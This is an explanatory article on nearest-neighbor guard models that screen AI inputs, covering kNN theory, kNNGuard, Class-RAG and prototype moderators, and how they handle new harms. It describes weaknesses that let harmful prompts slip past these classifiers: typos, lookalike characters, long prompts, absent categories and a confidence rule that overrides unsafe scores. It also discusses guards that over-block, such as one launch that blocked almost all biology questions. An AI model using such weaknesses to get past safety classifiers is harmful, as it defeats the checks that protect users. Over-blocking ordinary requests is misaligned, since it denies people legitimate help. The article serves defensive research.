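# Can nearest-neighbor guard models keep up with new kinds of harm?

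## What is a nearest-neighbor guard model, and what makes a harm new to it?

A guard model is a classifier that labels the inputs or outputs of an AI system safe or unsafe. It runs beside a larger model such as a chatbot, and checks the user's request before the chatbot answers or the answer before the user reads it. Guards can be small, so the extra check takes little compute. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples with about 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. The operator decides what happens after an "unsafe" label. For example, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched its model Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. It accepted a high number of false alarms because it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

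Most guard models are language models trained on labeled examples of harm. Training adjusts the model's weights, and the examples are not used afterward, so covering a new harm usually means training again. A nearest-neighbor guard model instead stores texts that people have labeled, and it labels a new text by finding the stored texts most similar to it. Each stored text with its label is an exemplar, and the whole set of exemplars is the library. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares guiding a moderator with codified rules to civil law, and guiding one with earlier rulings to common law. A nearest-neighbor guard takes the common-law approach, with no written rules.

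### From texts to distances

To rank texts by similarity, a computer needs to measure similarity as a number. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the text's embedding. One small, popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces 384 numbers for any text, whether it is a sentence or a page. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions, but a model has to be trained for this. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) reports that vectors taken straight from BERT, a language model widely used at the time, did worse on seven similarity tasks than a plain average of older word vectors. Cosine comparisons between BERT's sentence vectors worked well only after Reimers and Gurevych retrained the model.

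Cosine similarity is the usual measure. For a query q and an exemplar x it is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(q, x) = (q · x) / (‖q‖ ‖x‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, so it runs from 0 to 2. Many systems first scale every vector to length 1, which makes the distance between vectors q and x equal to 1 − q · x.

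This formula has no term for harm. *XSTest* (2023), a set of test prompts for over-cautious models, contrasts "kill a Python process", an ordinary programming task, with "kill a person". The two phrases share most of their words but have opposite labels. If an embedding model places them close together, the guard needs exemplars of both kinds nearby to separate them. If the embedding model gives them the same vector, adding exemplars can't separate them.

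### From distances to a verdict

The statisticians Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges introduced the k-nearest-neighbor (kNN) rule in 1951. The rule computes the distance from the query to every exemplar, keeps the k closest, and gives the query their most common label. With two labels, an odd k prevents ties.

Suppose a library holds six exemplars about office life. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses invented embeddings of only two numbers each. The query is "Write an email that looks like it comes from our IT desk and gets Anna to send me her password", and its embedding is (0.8, 0.6).

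| Exemplar | Label | Vector | Distance to query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Write a text message that tricks someone into giving me their PIN | unsafe | (1, 0) | 0.200 |
| B. Write an email from IT asking all staff to change their passwords | safe | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.040 |
| C. Write an email posing as IT to collect a colleague's login | unsafe | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.064 |
| D. Suggest a password policy for a small office | safe | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.648 |
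| E. How do I reset my own password? | safe | (0, 1) | 0.400 |
| F. Write a threatening note to my neighbor | unsafe | (0.6, −0.8) | 1.000 |

For exemplar C the dot product is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.936, which gives a distance of 0.064. With k = 3, the nearest exemplars are B, C and A. Two of the three are unsafe, so the guard correctly labels the query unsafe. With k = 1, the guard would pass the query as safe because only B, a safe exemplar, votes. With k = 5, it would also pass the query, because adding the harmless exemplars D and E makes the vote three to two for safe.

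A common variant gives closer neighbors more weight. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examines a guard that weights each vote by 1 divided by the distance. In the example, B then counts 25, C about 15.6 and A 5, so the unsafe side holds 45% of the total weight, which is the query's risk score. A guard with a 50% threshold would let the request through, while one with a 40% threshold would stop it. The same six exemplars can therefore lead to either verdict, depending on k, the weights and the threshold.

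### Why the design appeals

The operator can fix a miss like this by storing the missed request as a seventh exemplar with the label unsafe. Any close paraphrase then has an unsafe text as its nearest neighbor. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, a guard built at Meta, estimate that a change to the library takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining a model takes several days to weeks. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, report building a library for a new domain in under ten seconds. At the security company Sangfor, according to Ming and colleagues, retraining took from a few days to a couple of weeks per threat, and the team could handle only three or four new scenarios a month. The fast figures for library updates leave out the slow part, noticing the new harm and labeling an example of it, which is the same work for either kind of guard.

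A second advantage is that people can trace a verdict. In the example, texts B, C and A alone determine the label, and a moderator who disagrees can look at those three texts and correct or delete one. Verdicts are harder to trace in a retrieve-then-judge guard, which fetches the closest exemplars and gives them to a language model to make the decision. Chen and colleagues trained their language model to cite the exemplars behind each verdict, but in operation it outputs only the verdict, and its earlier training can outweigh the exemplars in the library.

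### The library, the traffic and the yardsticks

The number of exemplars in a library is n. It was six in the library above. It is 100 in the guard that Ronchetti examines, where k is 13, and 7,050 in the main library of Chen and colleagues. The intrinsic dimension d is the number of directions in which the embeddings really vary. It is often far smaller than the number of coordinates in each embedding, because the texts people write fill only a small part of the space. The number of exemplars a guard needs depends strongly on d.

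Exemplars are drawn from a probability distribution P, the library distribution, and live queries from Q, the traffic distribution. P and Q differ from the first day because people choose which exemplars to store, although the simplest theory assumes that the two are equal. Chen's team grouped its source texts into clusters and stored the central text of each, which gave 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe exemplars. Live traffic has a much smaller share of unsafe text. When Majumdar and colleagues labeled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky by hand, 2.7% were unsafe.

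Researchers mostly grade guards with three measures, all computed from the risk scores.

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision (the share of flagged texts that really are harmful) over all levels of recall (the share of harmful texts that the guard catches).
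- FPR@95 is the share of safe texts that the guard flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

The baseline for AUPRC depends on the test set. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of positives, which here is the share of harmful texts. That share is 0.5 on a balanced test and 0.027 on the random Bluesky posts, so an AUPRC of 0.5 is no better than chance on the first and well above chance on the second. When harm is rare, even a guard with a decent FPR@95 can raise mostly false alarms. At an FPR@95 of 10%, a guard screening those 1,000 posts would catch about 26 of the 27 harmful ones but also flag about 97 harmless ones, so roughly four out of five alarms would be false.

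### Four ways for a query to be new

The term "new harm" covers at least four ways a query can be new to a library. Each needs a different fix, and the later questions about guarantees, library size and detection have different answers for each.

**New wording of a covered harm.** "Compose a note that seems to be from the help desk, so Anna hands over her login" asks for the same thing as exemplar C in other words. Whether the guard catches it depends on whether the embedding model places it near C. The design suits this case best because each exemplar can cover many similar phrasings. Odd spelling can still move a text too far from the exemplar that covers it. On a test set about half harmful, the guard of Chen and colleagues kept a perfect AUPRC of 1.000 when the researchers changed the letter case, but its score fell to 0.877 with simulated typos and to 0.805 when they replaced letters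 with lookalike characters.

**A covered harm can arrive in a new format, language or length.** The request for Anna's password might be in Swahili, in a comment in a computer program, or on the ninth page of a contract. A human reader would see the same harm, but its vector may be far from C. *UniGuard* (2026) took cases that appear in several input formats and looked up each one's nearest neighbor in the embedding space of an ordinary guard model. That neighbor was the same case in another format only about 3% of the time.

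Prompt length alone can reduce a guard's performance by a comparable amount. Ronchetti tested a guard with a library of texts of at most 256 tokens (word pieces) on harmful-content prompts of various lengths. One half of the guard uses a language model's internal activations as its embeddings. Its AUROC averaged 0.742 on short prompts but 0.554 on prompts above 1,000 tokens, which is close to guessing. Using a separate library of longer examples raised the long-prompt figure to 0.722. The other half, which uses an ordinary sentence-embedding model, scored 0.785 on the long prompts because it reads only the first 256 tokens and the harmful topic ran through the whole text in this test set. It would have missed a harmful request that appeared only later in a prompt.

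In the case of an **absent category**, the library has no exemplar of the harm. Ming and colleagues encountered this when a bank noticed that its guard was letting through requests for help with gambling, a subject outside the guard's training. Such requests have no odd spelling or disguise that could reveal them. Suppose the request "Help me get my coworkers to bet their wages at my card table" has the vector (−0.8, 0.6) in the six-exemplar library. Its three nearest neighbors are D at 0.20, E at 0.40 and B at 1.00. All three are safe texts about passwords, so the vote is unanimous and the guard passes the request.

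The kNN rule always finds k neighbors, however far away they are, and cannot return "none of these". The neighbors voted two to one on the query the guard classified correctly and three to zero on the one it misclassified, so agreement among neighbors is a poor sign of safety here. The distances to the neighbors are more informative, averaging 0.53 for the gambling request and 0.10 for the password request, and a guard could use that gap as a warning.

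**A changed policy.** In the last kind, a policy change makes familiar text unsafe. Suppose a bank's assistant may discuss investments, and its library contains "Which fund should I put my savings in?" with the label safe. If the bank then forbids personal investment advice, the same question becomes unsafe, but the library still holds an exact match labeled safe. The closer a request is to that exemplar, the more confidently the guard applies the old label. Adding a new unsafe exemplar may not be enough, because if the three nearest exemplars are that one and two old safe ones, a majority vote still returns safe. The operator has to find the outdated exemplars and relabel or remove them.

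*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct label for each input stays the same, from semantic shift, which it formally defines as a change in the correct label for an input. For a guard with two labels, new wording, new formats and absent categories are all covariate shift. The gambling request, for example, was already harmful before it was stored. Research on image classifiers often counts unseen categories as semantic shift too, because there the category itself is the label. For the guard, only a changed policy alters the labels, so theorems that assume covariate shift do not apply to that case.

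How well relabeling works depends on the type of guard. Under a plain majority vote with odd k, reversing every label in the library reverses every verdict. When Chen and colleagues reversed the labels for their retrieve-then-judge guard, its verdict changed to unsafe for 99.5% of the texts that were actually safe, but changed to safe for only 12.3% of those that were actually unsafe. They attribute this resistance to the safety training of the underlying language model. An operator could probably tighten such a guard through its library much more easily than loosen it. The alternative is a guard that reads the written policy each time it checks a text, like the models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The operator then edits a rule instead of searching for exemplars to relabel, but the guard may not follow the edit. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that existing image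 guards often recognize risky content without reliably applying the changed rule.

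## How do existing guards turn a library into a verdict?

The simplest guard of this kind relies on a single match instead of a vote. According to *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, a page in its documentation, the product AISIX blocks a text if its similarity to any example on a "deny" list reaches a threshold. The operator can also supply a list of "allow" examples, and AISIX then blocks every text that resembles none of them.

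Suppose the three unsafe exemplars from the office library form the deny list, the three safe ones form the allow list, and both thresholds are 0.9. AISIX would block the password request because its similarity to exemplar C is 0.936. It would also block the gambling request, even though the library has no exemplar of gambling, because the request's similarity to anything on the allow list is at most 0.80. By the same rule, it would block a harmless request to book a meeting room unless the allow list contained a similar text.

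General-purpose guards can't refuse everything unfamiliar, so they weigh safe exemplars against unsafe ones. They can do this by taking a vote among the exemplars, averaging them, or giving a few to a language model.

### Direct voting: kNNGuard

kNNGuard, which Abdelfattah and colleagues published in July 2026, is the closest of these designs to the textbook kNN rule. Its standard library holds 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts. The main departure from the textbook is in the vectors. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector for every token, called a hidden state. The hidden state of the last token can draw on the whole text before it. kNNGuard uses these last-token states as embeddings, and the language model's weights stay fixed.

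Before reading the hidden states, the guard usually adds an instruction telling the language model to classify the prompt that follows as on-topic or off-topic. The last hidden state then comes from the point where the model is about to answer, so it can encode part of the model's own classification as well as the subject of the text. Ronchetti compared hidden states with ordinary sentence embeddings on a task where the guard had to spot answers that a given passage did not support. On short texts, voting over hidden states gave an AUROC above 0.99, while voting over sentence embeddings gave about 0.52, close to guessing.

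Ronchetti also restates the full calculation, which has four steps.

**Standardize the vectors.** The guard takes hidden states from nine evenly spaced layers. At each layer it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every coordinate over the library, and rescales each hidden state h:

h̃ = (h − μ) / σ

This stops a few coordinates with large values from dominating the distances. The guard then scales each vector to length 1.

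**Weight the layers.** Some layers separate safe from unsafe exemplars better than others. The guard measures this with the Fisher ratio, computed on the standardized vectors before they are scaled to length 1:

J = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (V₀ + V₁)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the means of the unsafe and safe exemplars, and V₁ and V₀ are the average squared distances of the exemplars from their own class mean. The weight of layer ℓ is

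α_ℓ = exp(J_ℓ) / Σₘ exp(J_m)

where the sum runs over all nine layers. In a library with equal numbers of safe and unsafe exemplars, J is 0.5 when the difference between the two classes accounts for a fifth of the total variance, and 2 when it accounts for half. The second layer would get about 4.5 times the weight of the first, so a weak layer still has some say.

**Vote.** At each layer the guard finds the k = 13 exemplars with the smallest cosine distances dᵢ from the query. With yᵢ = 1 for an unsafe exemplar and 0 for a safe one, the layer's score and the combined score are

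s_ℓ = Σᵢ (yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σᵢ (1 / dᵢ)

s_act = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ s_ℓ

**Add a second opinion.** The guard repeats the vote with sentence embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which gives a score s_emb. It treats the distance of each score from 0.5 as that score's confidence, c = |s − 0.5|. If the two confidences differ by more than 0.1, the more confident score wins outright. Otherwise the guard blends them:

s = (c_act · s_act + c_emb · s_emb) / (c_act + c_emb)

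For example, scores of 0.90 and 0.45 have confidences of 0.40 and 0.05, so the final score is 0.90. Scores of 0.70 and 0.35 have confidences of 0.20 and 0.15, and blend to 0.55.

This last step is weak against new harms because it treats agreement among neighbors as confidence, and the neighbors of the gambling request all agreed on the wrong label. If all 13 neighbors in the sentence-embedding vote are safe, s_emb is 0 and its confidence is 0.5, the maximum. A hidden-state score of 0.85 is then overridden, and a score of 0.95 is blended down to 0.45. With a threshold just above 0.5, no hidden-state score could get the request blocked.

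### How well kNNGuard performed

Abdelfattah and colleagues tested the guard in six domains and report an average F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 87.4%, at about 47 milliseconds per prompt. The guard scored highest on code instructions (99.1%), code outputs (99.3%) and medical prompts (95.3%), where it mostly had to decide whether a text belonged to the subject.

If 87.4% is a simple average of the six domains, the other three average about 77%. They are general safety, jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injection (commands planted in the text a model reads). For comparison, a guard that flags every text scores 67% on a test where half the texts are unsafe. Ronchetti's rerun on short prompts from a harmful-content benchmark also gave moderate results, with an AUROC of 0.810 using one language model and 0.746 using another.

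The trained rivals were slower than kNNGuard. Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1 averaged an F1 of 82.7% at 126 milliseconds, and Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 averaged 79.2% at 455 milliseconds. Abdelfattah and colleagues tested each rival only on its relevant domains and warn that the results are not fully comparable. Because the Safety Guard's figure comes from safety tests alone, the fairer comparison is probably with kNNGuard's 77% on safety. There, kNNGuard is still faster but has no clear lead in F1.

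Building the library of 100 prompts took 7.95 seconds, while fine-tuning the same language model with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights, took 6.97 hours. A library of 13,854 prompts gives a fairer comparison. It took 6.89 minutes to build, still about 60 times faster than the fine-tuning. Most of the smaller library's additional speed advantage comes from using fewer examples.

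### Prototypes: averages in place of exemplars

A guard can also reduce its library to averages. *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but...* (Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent-prototype moderator, which averages a language model's last-token hidden states for all safe training prompts into one prototype and those for all unsafe prompts into another. A new prompt gets the label of the closer prototype.

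The moderator measures closeness by Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences in directions where the examples vary a lot anyway. For a vector h and a class with mean μ_c, the squared distance is

D_c² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where the covariance matrix Σ describes how the coordinates vary around the class means.

In the office library, the unsafe exemplars average (0.853, −0.173) and the safe ones average (0.107, 0.920). By ordinary squared distance, the password request at (0.8, 0.6) is 0.601 from the unsafe mean and 0.583 from the safe mean, so the guard would narrowly pass it. By squared Mahalanobis distance, the request is about 6.2 from the unsafe mean and 8.5 from the safe mean, so the guard would correctly stop it. The request differs from the unsafe mean almost entirely in the second coordinate, where the exemplars vary more.

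The same effect shows up in real tests. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried four language models on eight sets of harmful prompts. With ordinary distance and only the last layer, average F1 was 75% to 84%. It rose to between 86% and 90% with Mahalanobis distance and several layers, which the moderator learns to weight from labeled data. WildGuard, a guard made by fine-tuning a whole language model, scored 89%.

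**What averaging saves.** Both classes share the same Σ, so the squared terms in h cancel when the guard compares the two distances:

D_safe² − D_unsafe² = 2hᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) + constant

The guard treats a positive result as unsafe. It needs only a few vectors per layer, about 24 kilobytes in a model whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates. The guard models that Chrabąszcz and colleagues use for comparison typically need about 16 gigabytes. If the chatbot itself supplies the hidden states, the guard adds negligible computation. By their formula for Llama-3-8B, using all 32 layers on a 100-token prompt adds about 0.00003% to the computation needed to read the prompt.

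The moderator also comes close to its full-data average F1 with few examples. With 100 random training examples, its average F1 was between 79% and 86%, depending on the language model. With the full training set, it was between 87% and 90%.

Averaging can leave a small cluster of harmful texts on the safe side of the boundary. The formula above is linear in h, so a single flat boundary separates safe from unsafe. If the cluster lies deep on the safe side, adding it to the library barely moves that boundary. For example, if gambling requests make up 1% of the unsafe examples, adding them moves the unsafe prototype 1% of the way from its old position toward the average gambling request. One new exemplar among 5,000 moves it about 0.02% of the way toward that exemplar. Under a kNN rule, by contrast, a few exemplars can make a small area unsafe even if the region around it is safe.

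Giving gambling its own prototype would avoid much of this dilution. The operator would then have to know that gambling is a separate category and collect enough examples for a reliable average.

The moderator's errors cluster by category. On one test set, the versions built on all four language models missed the same 24% of prompts about social stereotypes and 20% of those filed under "others", but none of those about violence or cyberattacks. Averaging could produce this pattern, but Chrabąszcz and colleagues point to subtle harms on which even human annotators disagree. Their breakdown by category isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

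### Retrieve-then-judge: Class-RAG

Class-RAG, the 2024 guard from Chen and colleagues, keeps its exemplars but takes no vote among them. Each entry in the library has a text, a label, an embedding and a short explanation of the label, which the language model Llama-3-70B wrote. A query goes through these steps:

1. An embedding model called DRAGON RoBERTa turns the query into a vector.
2. A search finds the two nearest safe exemplars and the two nearest unsafe ones. It uses L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance ‖q − x‖. For vectors of length 1, this gives the same ranking as cosine distance.
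3. The guard puts the four exemplars, their labels and explanations, and the query into one prompt.
4. A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B reads the prompt. The probability it gives to "unsafe" as its first output token is the risk score.

The search always returns two exemplars of each label, so a vote would always tie. The verdict instead depends on how the language model compares the query with the four exemplars and on what it learned about harm in training.

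Chen and colleagues trained the model on prompts in this format, taken from a dataset of 61,128 texts. Each training answer put the verdict before the citations and a short argument, so the deployed guard can stop after generating one token. Training took less than 3.5 GPU-hours, so computing time can account for only a small part of the days to weeks they estimate for retraining a guard.

The paper prints two of the prompts that the judge receives. In one, all four exemplars describe a surgeon operating calmly. "The surgeon's steady hand guides the scalpel" is labeled unsafe, on the grounds that it might encourage self-harm, while a near-copy about a "confident hand" is labeled safe. No distance between embeddings could reliably separate such pairs, and a language model trained on them learns the dataset's inconsistencies.

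In the other prompt, the query is a description of a clock tower with stray spaces inside the words. The search returned texts about a bearded storyteller, an old man with a cane, a dancer at a festival and a twirling child. One of the stored explanations is an error message. Like the kNN rule, the search returns a full set of exemplars even when the library has nothing relevant. Unlike a vote, a language model can ignore exemplars that don't fit, but the design doesn't force it to.

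The later *FORTRESS* (Chang and Tsai, 2025) skips the fine-tuning and combines retrieval with an off-the-shelf instruction-tuned language model. It also checks perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It reports an F1 of 91.6% across nine benchmarks. Chang and Tsai intend the perplexity check to catch attacks that resemble nothing in the library. The check should help with garbled or machine-generated attacks, but a plainly worded request for help with gambling is unlikely to have high perplexity.

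### Similarity search in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit for controlling what a chatbot talks about, already used retrieve-then-judge for a related job. The developer writes short standard descriptions of what users may want, called canonical forms, with example messages. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) explains that the toolkit selects examples for each new message and shows them to a language model, which writes a canonical form for the message and can create one the developer never listed. This form determines which of the developer's conversation rules apply. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that the toolkit shows the model five candidate intents.

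Similarity search is therefore a way of recognizing topics and intentions, but NeMo's ready-made safety checks work differently. The input checks in NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference* include trained guard models, a language model that checks compliance with a written policy, and heuristics for jailbreaks. A developer can make the toolkit match intents by embeddings alone, but this setting is off by default. With the setting on, if similarity is below an optional threshold, the toolkit falls back on the language model or on an intent chosen in advance, according to NVIDIA's reference page for the setting. kNNGuard's vote has no such fallback for a query far from everything in its library.

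NeMo's search has also become exact. The 2024 survey describes an approximate method, Annoy, which is faster but can miss some of the true nearest neighbors. NVIDIA's *Embedding Search Providers* now lists exact search as the default. Exact search is practical for libraries of a few thousand exemplars, and it removes one difference between real guards and the theory, which normally assumes that the guard finds the true neighbors.

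### What one new exemplar changes

How much a single addition to the library achieves depends on the design.

| | kNNGuard | Latent-prototype moderator | Class-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Vectors and labels of 100 prompts | A few vectors per layer | Thousands of texts with labels, vectors and explanations |
| What it learns from labeled data | Scaling and layer weights, computed from the library | Class means, covariance and layer weights | The weights of an 8-billion-parameter language model |
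| Effect of one new unsafe exemplar | One more possible vote among 13 | A tiny shift of one mean | One more text that the judge may read |

In kNNGuard, a new exemplar dominates the vote only for near-copies of itself. On the hallucination task, Ronchetti found that the 13 nearest neighbors lay at an average distance of about 0.7, even for short texts. Suppose the operator adds one gambling exemplar, and the other 12 neighbors of a new gambling request are safe texts at distance 0.7. The exemplar holds 85% of the weight if it is at distance 0.01 from the request, but only 14% at distance 0.35. The operator would need five gambling exemplars at that second distance to bring the unsafe share above half. Each addition also slightly changes the library's means and standard deviations, so the guard has to rescale all its stored vectors, which is quick.

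A single new exemplar has a better chance of reaching the judge in Class-RAG, which retrieves the two closest unsafe exemplars even if many safe texts lie closer to the query. One gambling exemplar can therefore reach the judge whenever someone asks about gambling, though the judge, a language model, may not change its verdict. In the prototype moderator, a single exemplar has almost no effect, and adding it requires the operator to have kept the covariance matrix or the original examples. At 4,096 coordinates, that matrix takes about 34 megabytes per layer in 16-bit numbers, compared with the 24 kilobytes the moderator needs to run.

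The designs also differ in how well the theorems about kNN classification describe them. In those theorems, the k closest examples under a given distance vote on the label. This directly describes each single vote in kNNGuard, whether in one layer or in the sentence-embedding space. The full guard is harder to describe this way because its scaling depends on the library and its final score combines ten votes.

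The theorems apply only loosely to the prototype moderator. As its training set grows, the two means and the covariance settle at fixed values, and so does the flat boundary between safe and unsafe. More examples then stop helping, even if a curved boundary would make fewer errors. A kNN rule can keep refining its boundary as exemplars are added, provided k grows suitably with the library.

For Class-RAG, the theorems can bound how far a query is likely to be from its nearest exemplar, but they can't determine how Llama-3-8B uses that exemplar to reach a verdict. The model may judge a query correctly even when the search returns no relevant text, or misjudge one despite a close match.

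## What does theory guarantee when live traffic resembles the library?

Most theorems about the kNN rule assume that the exemplars are independent random draws from the same distribution as the live queries, so that P equals Q.

### The error with unlimited exemplars

In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart worked out the error of the simplest rule, k = 1, as the library grows without limit. They compared it with the Bayes error R*, the lowest error any classifier can reach with the given embeddings. R* is above zero when texts with the same embedding can have different labels, for example because moderators disagree about them.

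Let η(x) be the chance that a text at point x is unsafe. The best possible classifier picks the likelier label and errs with probability min(η, 1 − η), and the average of this over all queries is R*. A 1-nearest-neighbor guard copies the label of the closest exemplar instead. As the library grows, that exemplar gets closer to the query, until its label is in effect a second random draw with the same η. The guard errs when the two draws differ, which happens with probability 2η(1 − η). Averaging over all queries gives

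limiting error = E[2η(1 − η)] ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

The inequality holds because m(1 − m) is concave in m, where m = min(η, 1 − η), so its average can't exceed its value at the average m. If R* is 5%, the limit is at most 9.5%.

Cover and Hart needed some continuity conditions to prove their inequality, but Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gives short proofs for every distribution. But when many users copy a text word for word, such as a popular jailbreak, the verdict on it depends on the label of whichever stored copy comes first, however large the library is. Letting all the exact copies vote solves this.

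The quantity 2η(1 − η) is also the chance that two randomly chosen annotators label the same text differently, so disagreement rates give a rough idea of the limit. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models disagreed on 10–20% of samples when labeling the safety dataset BeaverTails. If their labels were independent draws, a 1-nearest-neighbor guard would level off at 10–20% error against such labels. Even the best classifier would err on at least 5% of texts if the disagreement rate were 10%, and at least 11% if it were 20%. These figures are only approximate, because each model has fixed leanings and does not label at random.

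A vote among k neighbors can do better than a single neighbor. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, prove that the error approaches R* if k grows without limit but more slowly than n. For a fixed k of at least 10, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, bound the limiting error by (1 + √(8/k))R*. kNNGuard uses k = 13, which gives a bound of 1.78R*, only slightly better than the bound for a single neighbor.

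The error can approach these limits slowly as the library grows. Snapp, Psaltis and Venkatesh showed that for smooth distributions, the gap between the 1-nearest-neighbor error and its limit shrinks like n^(−2/d), where n is the number of exemplars and d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. Halving the gap takes 32 times as many exemplars when d is 10, and about 1,000 times as many when d is 20.

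### A guarantee for a finite library

A guarantee for a finite library is easiest to derive when there are no borderline texts, meaning that every safe text is at least γ from every unsafe one in straight-line distance. We can then divide the region containing the texts into r cells, each with a diameter below γ.

1. Take a query whose cell contains an exemplar. That exemplar is less than γ away, so the nearest exemplar in the whole library is also less than γ away.
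2. Texts with opposite labels are at least γ apart, so the nearest exemplar has the same label as the query, and the 1-nearest-neighbor rule is correct.
3. The guard can therefore err only on queries in empty cells. Its error is at most the missing mass, the total probability of the cells that contain no exemplar.
4. Let pᵢ be the probability that a query falls in cell i. A random exemplar misses the cell with probability 1 − pᵢ, and n independent exemplars all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected missing mass is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.
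5. Because 1 − p ≤ e^(−p), each term is at most p·e^(−np). This expression is largest at p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(en).
6. Adding up r such terms gives the guarantee:

expected error ≤ Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ ≤ r/(en)

To push the bound down to 1%, the operator needs about 37 random exemplars per cell.

The six-exemplar office library is too small for any guarantee. The password request is unsafe, but its straight-line distance from the safe exemplar B is only 0.28, so γ is at most 0.28. Covering the circle of all unit vectors then takes r = 23 cells. With n = 6 exemplars, the bound r/(en) is 1.4, which is useless because a probability never exceeds 1.

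Most of the missing mass comes from rare texts. A cell that receives ten exemplars on average is empty less than 0.005% of the time, but a cell that receives one on average is empty about 37% of the time.

The guarantee also covers only the average error over all traffic, so a guard can have a low error and still miss many harmful texts. Only 2.7% of the random Bluesky posts are harmful, so a guard that passed everything would have an error of 2.7%, and one with an error of 1% could still miss 37% of the harmful posts. Repeating the derivation for unsafe texts alone gives a bound on these misses. The expected share of harmful queries that the guard misses is at most r_u/(e·n_u), where n_u is the number of unsafe exemplars and r_u is the number of cells in which unsafe texts occur. A library that mirrors traffic has few unsafe exemplars, which is a good reason to store more of them than random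 sampling would supply.

With perfect labels and a clean gap between safe and unsafe texts, voting weakens the guarantee. A majority vote among 13 neighbors is certain to be right if the query's cell contains at least seven exemplars. A lemma in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook bounds the expected probability that a query falls in a cell with fewer than seven by 14r/n, about 38 times the bound for k = 1. Voting is useful when labels are uncertain.

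### Allowing for borderline texts

Real moderation has borderline texts, so the theory replaces the gap γ with two weaker conditions. The smoothness condition limits how fast the chance of harm changes between nearby texts:

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖^α

With α = 1, the change is at most proportional to the distance. The margin condition limits how much traffic is close to a coin flip:

P(|η(X) − ½| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^β

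With β = 0 this rules out nothing, and a higher β means fewer borderline texts. Under both conditions, and if no part of the region is too sparsely populated, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta's results give

error − R* ≤ constant × n^(−α(1+β)/(2α+d)), with k proportional to n^(2α/(2α+d))

The choice of k balances two errors. The guard in effect estimates η(x) by the share of unsafe labels among k neighbors, and chance moves that share by about 1/√k. The second error arises because the neighbors lie some distance from x, where η may be different. They fill a ball that contains about k/n of the traffic. In d dimensions its radius is about (k/n)^(1/d), so η can differ by about (k/n)^(α/d) across it. A larger k reduces the first error and increases the second. They are equal when k is about n^(2α/(2α+d)), and both are then about t = n^(−α/(2α+d)).

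The guard disagrees with the best classifier mostly where η is within about t of ½. The margin condition limits this region to at most C·t^β of the traffic. A wrong label there adds at most 2t to the chance of error, so the total excess is about t^(1+β), which is the rate above. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta note that no method can achieve a better rate on all problems that meet these conditions.

The rate depends heavily on β. With α = 1 and d = 10, halving the excess error takes 4,096 times as many exemplars if β = 0, 64 times if β = 1, and 8 times if β = 3. A clearer policy or a better embedding model that leaves fewer borderline texts could therefore help more than a much larger library.

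Chaudhuri and Dasgupta also prove a bound that needs no smoothness condition, but it requires k to exceed 4 ln(2/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of drawing an unlucky library. At δ = 5% that is 14.8, so kNNGuard's 13 neighbors are too few. They also make up 13% of its standard library, a very large neighborhood. With k = 100 and 7,050 exemplars, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that the guard agrees with the best classifier on all but 5% of the traffic plus the texts near the boundary. A text is near the boundary unless every ball around it containing up to about 2.3% of the traffic has an unsafe share at least 0.19 away from ½, on the correct side.

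Sparse regions weaken the result. In *Classification with the Nearest Neighbor Rule in General Finite Dimensional Spaces*, Gadat, Klein and Marteau (2014) allow the density of texts to fall toward zero and let k vary from place to place. For α = 1 their exponent is (1+β)/(2+β+d), only slightly worse than before. However, they need an assumption about how much of the traffic lies in sparse regions, and they prove that no uniform rate exists without one. The hardest case is when the correct label switches repeatedly in sparse regions, where unusual requests are found.

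### Faster rates when borderline texts are very rare

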